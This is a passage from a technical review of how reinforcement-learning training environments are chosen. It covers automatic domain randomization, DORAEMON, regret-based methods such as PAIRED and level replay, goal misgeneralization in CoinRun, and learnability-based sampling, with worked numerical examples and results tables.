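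For the Rubik's cube, conventional software worked out the sequence of moves and the policy carried them out. OpenAI had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one, and used the same scramble in every trial. The full scramble took 43 successful moves, of which 26 were face rotations and 17 were flips of the whole cube. The best policy, after months of training, averaged 26.8 successful moves over ten trials. It completed half the scramble in six trials and the full scramble in two, a 20% success rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

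These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images instead, the same policy averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the scramble. After two weeks of training at a smaller scale, the automatic policy averaged 3.8 moves and the manual one 1.8, and neither ever got halfway.

### Gradual widening against fixed ranges

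Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges gradually as the policy trains. To test whether the gradual widening itself helps, OpenAI took the ranges that four of its automatic block policies had reached and trained new policies on them from scratch, with the ranges fixed. It trained another policy with automatic widening for the same length of time. In simulation, the policy with automatic widening reached a high score much sooner than any of the others, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer training took. Wide fixed ranges slowed learning even though the reward gave partial credit for progress towards the target orientation. OpenAI compared these policies only in simulation, so a policy trained for long enough on the same wide ranges might still transfer equally well.

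The method brought much smaller gains for the network that estimates the block's position and orientation from camera images. With similar training times, automatic ranges reduced the position error on real images from 8.53 to 7.85 mm and the orientation error from 5.19 to 5.09 degrees. That network learned from labelled images, so it received a correction for every image, however difficult. This may be why starting with easy images helped it less.

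### Widening all the ranges at once

A boundary test gives information about one boundary only, and many tests lead to no change. Tiboni and colleagues developed an alternative called DORAEMON, short for Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization, which adjusts the whole distribution using ordinary training episodes. The designer provides a rule that classifies each episode as a success or a failure. After training a policy with weights $\theta_i$ on the distribution $p_{\phi_i}$, DORAEMON looks for new settings $\phi$ that solve

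$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta_i, \phi) \geq \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad D_{KL}\left(p_\phi \,\Vert\, p_{\phi_i}\right) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(p_\phi)$ is the entropy of the whole distribution, not divided by the number of parameters. $G(\theta_i, \phi)$ is the policy's success rate on contexts drawn from $p_\phi$, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable rate, usually 0.5. The limit $\epsilon$ prevents large jumps, as in SimOpt.

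DORAEMON estimates the success rate on a candidate distribution by giving new weights to the $K$ episodes it already has:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_\phi(c_k)}{p_{\phi_i}(c_k)}\,\sigma_k$$

where $\sigma_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose half the episodes come from the middle fifth of a friction range, where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and half from the rest of the range, where it succeeds 30% of the time. The current success rate is 60%. A wider candidate distribution draws only 40% of its values from the middle. Episodes from the middle then get a weight of 0.8 and the others 1.2, and the estimate is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 1.2 = 0.54$, which is acceptable. With 30% from the middle, the estimate is 0.48, which is too low. The distribution can't spread that far until the policy improves on unusual floors.

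The estimated success rate can be too high, so the actual rate may drop below $\alpha$ after an update. If it does, DORAEMON first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate, which may be narrower. Tiboni and colleagues found this step crucial for recovering from excessive randomization.

Requiring a success rate higher than 0.5 can keep useful variation out of training. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the choice of minimum success rate, $\alpha$, with a simulated cart that has to hold its position on a slope. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, no policy can hold the cart on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. For every value of $\alpha$ they tried, the policy learned to hold the cart on all the possible slopes. Lower values only added more impossible slopes to training.

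On six simulated benchmark tasks, DORAEMON learned faster, generalized better or both. Its policies beat those trained on fixed wide ranges, even in tasks where its distribution eventually became just as wide. In two tasks, performance later declined, probably because the widening distribution had begun to include very hard or impossible contexts. Tiboni and colleagues therefore kept the best policy from each run rather than the last.

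The box-pushing policies were also tested on a real arm. The box had an off-centre weight, and a trial succeeded if the box stopped within 3 cm of the target.

| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Success on the robot, 30 trials | Mean distance from target on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60% | 2.7 cm |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 46.7% | 7.4 cm |
| OpenAI's automatic method | 30.5% | 26.7% | 4.2 cm |
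| No randomization | 15.1% | 13.3% | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |

LSDR, an earlier method, adapts the training distribution to perform well over a reference range chosen by the designer. DORAEMON succeeded 18 times and LSDR 14, a difference that could easily be chance. DORAEMON's lead over OpenAI's method, which succeeded 8 times, is more convincing. But OpenAI's method left the box closer to the target on average than LSDR did, so the ranking of those two depends on the 3 cm limit for success. Tiboni and colleagues think OpenAI's method widened its ranges too slowly to include enough variety.

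Setting the randomization ranges automatically may save work without improving on good manual ranges. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DORAEMON, an automatic method, performed about as well as uniform ranges the researchers had tuned by hand.

### Choosing within fixed ranges

Active Domain Randomization, by Mehta and colleagues, has the same initials as OpenAI's method, but it keeps the ranges fixed and changes how often the agent trains on each part of them. The designer chooses a reference environment, usually the simulator's default settings. The agent runs in both the reference environment and randomized ones, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recordings of the two. A group of sampling policies proposes the contexts for training and earns a reward when the discriminator correctly identifies a recording as coming from a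 randomized environment. An additional term in their learning rule pushes the policies apart to keep their proposals varied.

Mehta and colleagues tested Active Domain Randomization on a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder. An agent trained on uniformly sampled engine strengths failed with the weakest engines, while one trained with Active Domain Randomization performed nearly as well as an agent trained only on the hard range from 8 to 11. The method sampled strengths roughly uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then favoured strong engines until the agent had mastered them, and finally moved to weak ones.

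Mehta and colleagues compared Active Domain Randomization with uniform randomization on two tasks with a small real robot arm. They trained five policies separately for each method and tested each policy on 25 random goals in each setting. Active Domain Randomization did as well or better, and its results varied less.

Unusual behaviour is an imperfect sign of a useful environment. A policy that correctly pushes a heavy puck harder also behaves differently than in the reference environment, so the agent could practise with heavy pucks more than it needs to. Impossible environments cause a more serious problem. When Mehta and colleagues allowed engine strengths as low as 6, the samplers concentrated on engines too weak to land safely, and the agent learned degenerate behaviour. They corrected the range by hand. Regret, the best attainable return minus the agent's own, would be low in such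 an environment because no policy can do well there.

### Harder ground for walking robots

Designers of walking robots often apply a curriculum to the terrain. *LocoWM* (2026) describes a standard rule that gives each simulated robot its own difficulty level, so different robots can practise at different levels at the same time. A robot moves up a level if it walks past half the length of its terrain, and down if it covers less than half the distance it was commanded to walk. If the terrain is 8 metres long and the command is to walk 6 metres, a robot that covers 4.5 metres moves up, one that covers 3.5 metres stays, and one that covers 2 metres moves down.

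A terrain curriculum can run alongside fixed randomization ranges. *Push the Limit* (2026) trained a sprinting humanoid on increasingly difficult rough ground, waves and slopes, while the ranges for its physical parameters stayed the same. A curriculum can also control the ranges. In *LUCID* (2026), which trains dexterous robots, each simulated environment has a difficulty from 0 to 10 that goes up after a success and down after a failure. The average difficulty across all environments sets the width of the adaptive ranges. If four environments were at levels 2, 5, 6 and 7, the average would be 5 and the ranges would be halfway between their narrowest and widest settings.

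*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied a more cautious curriculum to the physics of four-legged robots. It sorted the parameters into seven groups, including motor properties, mass, pushes and centre of mass, and widened one group at a time. The program accepts a wider range only if the robot stays up and follows its commands in that range, and still does almost as well as before in the last accepted one. Otherwise the program reloads the saved policy and can try a smaller expansion, 40% of the way from the accepted range to the failed one. For example, if the robot had mastered pushes of up to 1 metre per second and failed at 2, the next attempt would be 1.4.

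Without the return to a saved policy, the simulated robot could not reliably stay upright in the hard ranges, and training on those ranges from the start collapsed. Logs from 65 earlier runs also support the check for forgetting. Further progress followed 86% of the training stages that met both conditions, compared with 56% of those in which the robot coped with the new range but had got worse in the old one.

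Training on more kinds of variation did not always help. In a deliberately extreme simulated test that changed all seven groups at once, a policy trained on four of them succeeded in 36.8% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for one trained on all seven. Bai and colleagues conclude that easy or conflicting kinds of variation took up training that the policy needed for the hard ones. The policy trained on all seven did better when only the starting position, ground contact or inertia changed.

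Hardware tests on a Unitree Go2 included locked knees, legs lengthened by 15 cm and a load of iron balls. A policy trained on narrow fixed ranges could not walk forward on the lengthened legs and could not balance with the front knees locked. This shows the benefit of training on a wider range of physics, but the tests did not include a policy trained on fixed wide ranges.

### What the designer still decides

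*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes automatic domain randomization as automating part of the design. People still have to choose which parameters to vary. OpenAI had to write its own models of motor backlash and delay, which the simulator lacked, before the algorithm could vary them. To cover effects that nobody had thought of, OpenAI added small neural networks with random weights that interfered with the hand's actions and pushed the object. The weights changed between episodes, and the algorithm adjusted the strength of the interference. In simulated transfer tests, these networks worked better than opponents trained to make the policy fail, and OpenAI attributes this to the random networks' greater diversity.

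Many recent systems also keep fixed outer limits. *ADEPT* (2026) widens its ranges towards preset bounds when the success rate passes a threshold, and an object's mass can reach three times its normal value. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) instead follows a fixed schedule, raising gravity from zero to its normal value over the first 130,000 steps and then introducing random pushes. Such a schedule is simple, but the task keeps getting harder even if the policy has fallen behind.

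The thresholds also need tuning. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) tried five values of DORAEMON's limit $\epsilon$ in each environment and then five success thresholds. For OpenAI's method, it tried five lower thresholds and set the step by hand to a tenth of each parameter's full interval. Bai and colleagues chose their groups, outer limits and acceptance thresholds by hand.

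The step size can determine which behaviour the agent learns. In the earlier example, the fast policy earns 10 when friction is within 0.05 of 0.5, and the steady policy earns 7 when friction is between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose OpenAI's method starts at a friction of 0.5, and training always finds the best policy for the current range. The method moves a boundary outward if the return there is at least 6 and inward if it is 3 or less. With a step of 0.02, the range never grows beyond 0.44–0.56. The fast policy averages at least 8.3 over every range reached, so training keeps it, but it earns 0 at 0.44 and 0.56, so the boundaries move back in. With a step of 0.05, the range can grow from 0.45–0.55 to 0.45–0.60 in one move. The fast policy's average then drops to 6.7, so training switches to the steady policy and the range can widen to 0.3–0.8. The robot trained with the smaller step would fall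 on the real floor, where friction is 0.62.

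## Can choosing environments by regret protect the agent in rare cases?

Policies trained with the curricula in the previous section are mostly judged by average return or success rate, which can hide failures in rare environments. Two other criteria give such environments more weight: worst-case return, which is the policy's lowest return in any environment, and worst-case regret, which is its largest shortfall from the best return attainable in the same environment.

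In an invented example, a designer has to choose between policies P and Q for three environments.

| | A | B | C | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| Best attainable return | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of P | 10 | 2 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 6 |
| Return of Q | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7.55 | 0 | 2 |

P has the higher average return. It earns 6 less than it could in B, but this lowers its average by only 0.3. Q has the lower worst-case regret, since its regrets in A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, while P's are 0, 6 and 0. Both policies have the same worst-case return, because no policy earns anything in C.

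Choosing Q lowers the average return by 1.55 per episode if the probabilities are right. If the probability of C stays at 0.05, Q has the higher average only when the probability of B exceeds about 0.27. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore suits a designer who has little confidence in the distribution $p(c)$, or for whom a failure in B would do more damage than the returns reflect.

If $V_c^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$ and $V_c^{*}$ is the best attainable there, the three criteria are

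$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[V_c^{\pi}\right], \qquad \max_\pi \min_c V_c^{\pi}, \qquad \min_\pi \max_c \left(V_c^{*} - V_c^{\pi}\right)$$

All three criteria have counterparts in decision theory, as Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Uniform domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats every possibility as equally likely. The second criterion is Wald's maximin rule, and the third is Savage's minimax regret.

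Changing the probabilities in $p(c)$ cannot always correct the weakness of averaging. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five environments, in which a return of 75 or more counts as success. A cautious policy earns 75 in every environment. Five other policies each earn 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. Whatever probabilities the designer chooses, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, so training for average return never selects the cautious policy. Minimax regret does select it, because its worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the other five.

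Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, and the gap between the lowest successful return and the highest failing return is larger than the spread of returns within either group. A policy chosen by minimax regret then also succeeds in all of those environments.

### When the worst case is impossible

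In worst-case training, a second network called the adversary sets the environment parameters, and its reward rises as the agent's return falls. If the adversary can create an environment like C, it can't earn more reward by creating any other, so the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues observed this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied turning forces to the joints, and the limit on its strength rose over 300 training iterations from a tenth of the robot's own strength to equal strength. Once the limit was gone, the adversary pushed the robot's return down to zero for the rest of training.

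An agent can also learn bad behaviour from an impossible environment. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) built a small grid world in which a platform stands in lava and the agent has to find a goal it cannot see. The agent loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and stepping into lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time. An agent that searches the platform without finding the goal loses 20 points, so the agent learned to jump into the lava at once and lose 15. An agent trained with plain domain randomization learned the same behaviour, since most of the randomly placed goals were in lava too.

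Lanier and colleagues propose Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning, which keeps the worst-case criterion but restricts it to feasible environments, where some policy can earn at least a threshold return. The designer sets the threshold but does not need to know which environments meet it. For each environment the adversary proposes, the program trains a separate policy to estimate the best attainable return. If the estimate is below the threshold, the program gives the adversary a large penalty.

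In the example with P and Q, a threshold of 1 rules out C. The worst returns become 2 for P and 7 for Q, so the method chooses Q. A threshold of 9 would also rule out B, and the method would choose P, with a worst return of 10 against 8 for Q. Setting the threshold therefore requires the designer to judge, before training, which hard environments matter.

In the lava world, the method produced the best worst-case return among goals on the platform. Training on regret also led the adversary to choose mostly reachable goals, but the agent's worst-case return was lower. Worst-case regret and worst-case return can favor different policies even when every environment is solvable. Suppose the best attainable returns are 10 in an easy environment and 3 in a hard one. A policy that earns 8 in the easy environment and 1 in the hard one has a worst-case regret of 2. A policy that earns 5 and 3 has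 a worst-case regret of 5, but its worst-case return is 3 instead of 1.

Lanier and colleagues repeated the comparison on three simulated robots pushed by random horizontal forces, using three thresholds for each. Their method reliably trained policies with a high worst-case return among feasible forces, whereas domain randomization and choosing environments by regret matched it only at some thresholds. But their adversary finds environments by random search, and training a separate policy for every candidate would take a lot of computation in a simulator with many parameters.

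### PAIRED and its three players

Dennis and colleagues use the term "unsupervised environment design" for a broader approach, in which the designer supplies a simulator with free parameters and an algorithm chooses their values to suit the current policy. Domain randomization is the simplest case, in which the algorithm ignores the policy. Dennis and colleagues' own algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to use, the antagonist is a second agent for comparison, and the adversary builds the environments.

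1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes in the maze.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

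The adversary gains nothing from walling off the goal, since both agents would earn 0, making the estimated regret 0. If faster solutions earn more, it also gains less from needlessly hard mazes. For example, if the protagonist fails in two mazes and the antagonist earns 0.9 in the shorter one and 0.6 in the longer one, the adversary gets more reward from the shorter maze. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one, so a curriculum develops without a preset schedule.

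Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve if two conditions hold. The process must settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own policy, and the adversary and antagonist must also be unable to do better by changing theirs together. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as one player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, then applies the standard theorem for two-player zero-sum games. Dennis and colleagues do not show that training reaches such an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

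They tested the protagonist in human-designed mazes it had never trained on. They trained each method five times and gave each trained agent ten trials per maze.

| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case return | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

Domain randomization did well on easier tests that changed only the number of obstacles. It failed on the hard mazes, probably because randomly scattered blocks almost never form long corridors, so the agent had little practice following them. PAIRED still failed in most trials.

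### Replaying hard environments

PAIRED trains an adversary to build environments, whereas Prioritized Level Replay draws them at random and stores those with the highest estimated regret in a fixed-size buffer. (A "level" is a single environment, such as one maze.) At the start of each episode, Prioritized Level Replay replays a level from the buffer with probability $p$ and otherwise draws a new one. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that the replay probabilities favour levels with high estimated regret and levels with old estimates, which may be wrong because the policy has since changed.

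Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, gave the method a theoretical basis and changed it. They assume that the scores measure regret and that returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. At a Nash equilibrium, the policy's worst-case regret is then at most

$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

above the lowest achievable. With returns between 0 and 1 and replay in half the episodes, this margin is 1, the largest regret possible, so the result guarantees nothing. With replay in 90% of episodes, the margin is 0.2. It arises because the agent also trains on the random environments, which favour policies with a good average. Robust Prioritized Level Replay removes the margin by using new random environments only to compute scores. The policy learns only from replayed ones, and so from less data.

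Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times on mazes. Across all the test mazes, the robust replay method did significantly better than both domain randomization and the original replay method after the same number of policy updates. Both replay methods, trained for 250 million steps, also outperformed PAIRED trained for 3 billion.

In a second experiment, agents trained to drive a simulated racing car on random closed tracks, then drove on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. Domain randomization produced moderately good drivers because rewards were frequent and random tracks sometimes contain hairpin bends. Robust replay did significantly better, but PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Its adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy ones. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a great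 deal, but it still did worse than domain randomization. The benefit of training on regret therefore depends heavily on how an algorithm finds environments and measures regret in them.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a source of new environments to robust replay. After the agent trains on a stored maze, ACCEL makes small random edits to it, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point. It then estimates the regret of the edited mazes and keeps those with high estimates. Difficulty can build up over many edits, so the random generator does not have to produce a hard maze in one attempt.

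### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

Calculating the regret in an environment requires knowing the best return that any policy could earn there. A shortest-path algorithm can find this return in a small maze, but in a complex task, finding it means solving the environment, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. Practical methods therefore use estimates.

Most estimates use the value function $V(s)$, a network's prediction of the return still to come from state $s$. At each step, the prediction error is

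$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. The error is positive if the step went better than predicted. Jiang and colleagues used two estimates for an episode of $T$ steps. Positive value loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\right)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo is

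$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever earned in that environment.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object to both. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than expected, although a hard environment is more likely to make it do worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one very good episode, which is unlikely in the hardest environments. They propose Maximised Negative Advantage, which compares the best prospects the agent had during an episode with what became of them. Let

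$$Y_t^{(j)} = \sum_{k=t}^{t+j-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^{j}\, V(s_{t+j})$$

be the return from time $t$ as it looks $j$ steps later, made up of the rewards received so far and the prediction for the rest. The estimate over $n$ steps is

$$\hat{G}_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \leq j \leq n} Y_t^{(j)} - Y_t^{(n)}$$

The method takes a weighted average of these over different values of $n$ and then averages over the episode.

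An invented maze shows how the three estimates differ. The episode has two decisions. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the agent has reached it at least once before. The value function predicts 0.6 at the start, then 0.2 after a wrong first turn or 0.8 after a correct one. There is no discounting, $\lambda$ is 1, and every estimate extends to the end of the episode.

| Estimate | Wrong turn, agent fails | Right turn, agent succeeds |
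|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.3 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Maximised Negative Advantage | 0.4 | 0 |

Positive value loss ranks the success above the failure. It still works fairly well in practice, perhaps because an environment where the agent does better than expected is at least solvable. Mead and colleagues say that this preference biases selection towards environments the agent already solves most of the time. One alternative is to choose environments by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is highest where the agent succeeds about half the time.

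Mead and colleagues' own estimate has the opposite weakness. If the value function is too optimistic about an unsolvable maze, every failure looks like a missed opportunity and the maze gets a high score. They therefore set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This removes the impossible mazes, but it also removes solvable ones until the agent solves them in some other way. They report that, with this rule, their estimate improved on earlier ones in all the methods they tried.

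Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep positive value loss but consider it incomplete, because the agent may also lose return by misjudging how the environment will respond. They therefore train another network to predict the next state and add its average error, multiplied by a constant, to the score. A second term favors environments that help with others, by measuring how much the estimated difficulty of the replayed environments falls after the agent trains on a given one. If the estimates for two replayed mazes fall from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.3, the term is 0.1. Cho and colleagues describe this as a substitute that takes less computation than calculating each environment's exact contribution.

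On 12 mazes that the agent had not trained on, TRACED's mean success rate after 10,000 policy updates was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms (as 61% would be to 50%), for 6% more training time. TRACED also did better after 10,000 updates than ACCEL, robust replay and domain randomization did after 20,000. These results support using the combined score to choose training mazes, but they do not establish that it measures regret accurately. The next state can be hard to predict even in an easy environment if that environment is random.

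### Regret that no policy can remove

Choosing environments by regret can hold back learning, even when regret is measured perfectly, if the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. Suppose two environments look identical, but a prize worth 10 is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent may open only one door. The best attainable return is 10 in each environment, but no policy can always choose correctly. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by opening each door half the time, which gives an expected regret of 5 in both environments.

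If the environments also include a maze that the agent can recognize immediately, and the best return there is 4, an agent that has learned nothing about the maze has a regret of at most 4 in it. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing the doors, where the agent can improve no further, and never chooses the maze. The policy untrained on the maze also satisfies the minimax regret criterion, because its worst regret is still the 5 from the doors.

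*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) addresses this stagnation with a method called ReMiDi. It first finds a minimax regret policy, then keeps that policy's behaviour in the environments the adversary chose and starts a new adversary on the rest. In the example, the second adversary would choose the maze, and the agent would learn to solve it while continuing to open doors at random. ReMiDi repeats this until it has covered every environment, and each round can only lower the bound on regret in the environments that remain. A round can end, for example, when regret stops falling. ReMiDi is a proof of concept and does not require a particular adversary, so it can use PAIRED's or a replay buffer.

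Oversampling certain environments also makes the agent overestimate how common they are, which matters when it has to guess what it cannot observe.

### Larger environments

Replay depends on the random generator to produce a useful environment first. Mead and colleagues give the example of mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can walk to the goal and treat the door as another wall. The door blocks every path in only a small fraction of mazes, and in those the agent has to fetch the key. If that fraction were one in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 random mazes would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. Mead and colleagues found that replay methods fail as the mazes get larger.

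A network that learns to build mazes could do better, but it receives a single score after placing dozens of objects, which makes it hard to learn which of them affected the score. Some may be in corners that the agent never saw. Mead and colleagues' method, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), builds the maze while the agent explores it. The generator fills in each new area as it comes into the agent's view and is then rewarded for the regret estimated over the agent's next few steps, so each reward relates to a recent decision.

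Combined with Maximised Negative Advantage, DEGen matched or exceeded replay methods in small environments and did substantially better in large ones. The approach relies on the agent seeing only part of its surroundings, so it would be harder to apply to friction or motor delay, which affect the agent from the first step. All the experiments in this section so far used mazes, games and robots in simulation, so they provide no direct evidence about crossing the reality gap.

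### Rare environments that reveal the wrong goal

A rare environment may be the only one in which the reward distinguishes the intended goal from something that usually accompanies it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training, the layout varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than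 incompetence, since a capable agent can do more harm.

The agent's score alone may not reveal the mistake, because the agent often collects the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, an agent trained with the coin at the end collected it in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

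Diverse level layouts had not prevented the problem, but Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined whether training on regret can help when such levels are even rarer. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a mouse has to find cheese that is in the top-left corner of all but 1% of mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99% of mazes and at most 1 in the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this policy, even though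 its worst-case regret is close to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, the shortfall in average return that training leaves, then training could produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return on any distribution of the same levels, provided it can see which level it is in. If it can't, the guarantee weakens by the difference between the irreducible regret in the worst levels and that in deployment, as with the two doors. The reward must also be correct in the rare levels. Maximizing worst-case return doesn't give the same protection if some levels have a low best return.

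They tested this in three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

- **Cheese in the corner.** The usual position of the cheese is the top-left corner, and a distinguishing level has it elsewhere.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish, and a distinguishing level separates the two.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens with a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

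With domain randomization, about 10% of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels for the mouse to learn the intended goal in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. With fewer, it did well on ordinary levels but pursued the corner, the dish or the keys on distinguishing levels.

Regret-based methods usually replayed the distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. With the cheese in the corner, all of these methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best return in each maze performed best. It remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, including 1 in 100,000.

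That calculation isn't possible in most tasks. The practical alternative is to subtract the current policy's average return from the highest return ever achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests. Suppose the mouse has never opened more than one of the three chests in a distinguishing level and now opens one every time. The estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is about 2. If the mouse opens two chests on average in an ordinary level but once opened three, the estimated regret there is 1. The sampler then favours ordinary levels, and the mouse gets even less practice in the levels that would correct its goal.

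Rare levels also have to enter the buffer before they can be replayed. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls and starting positions but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, agents trained with ACCEL could learn the intended goal even if the generator never produced a distinguishing level. However, the designer still had to make the cheese's position editable.

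## Should training concentrate on environments the agent sometimes solves?

Regret is hard to estimate because the best attainable return is usually unknown. When every episode ends in success or failure, a training program can instead use the agent's success rate $p$, which it can measure directly. Learnability, $p(1-p)$, is highest in environments that the agent solves half the time.

### Learnability as a variance

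Let $X$ be 1 if the agent succeeds in an episode and 0 if it fails. The mean of $X$ is $p$. Since $X^2 = X$, the mean of $X^2$ is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\text{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

For a success rate $p$, the formula $p(1-p)$ equals 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at 0.9, 0.0475 at 0.05, and 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) interprets the formula as the chance of a success to learn from, $p$, multiplied by the room for improvement, $1-p$.

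A learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce if every episode ends the same way. When outcomes vary, theSpeed of learning can depend on the success rate, as it does for an agent with one parameter, $\theta$, that picks the right one of two doors with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of this function is $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, so raising $\theta$ by 0.1 raises the success rate by about 0.025 at $p = 0.5$ but by only about 0.005 at $p = 0.05$. The size of a training step is also proportional to this slope, so at the same learning rate, one update improves the success rate about 28 times as much at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.05$.

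Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, derive a more general limit for tasks that give a reward only at the end:

$$\lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Big\lVert \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big\rVert^2\right] p(1-p)$$

For small steps, the improvement from one update is proportional to the left side, the squared length of the gradient. The first factor on the right measures how strongly the probabilities of the chosen actions respond to the policy's weights. The derivation assumes that certain terms from different time steps are uncorrelated. The two sides are equal in the example with the doors, but in general the right side is only an upper limit. Low learnability therefore tends to rule out a large improvement, but high learnability doesn't guarantee one. The limit also applies only to improvement in the training environment, and a designer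 may care more about other environments.

### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues turned the formula into a training method called Sampling for Learnability. With its default settings, the program repeats these steps:

1. Draw 5,000 random environments and run the current policy for 2,000 steps in each, without training on the results.
2. Calculate the success rate and learnability in each environment.
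3. Keep the 1,000 environments with the highest learnability.
4. Train for 50 policy updates, drawing half the environments from this buffer and half from the random generator.

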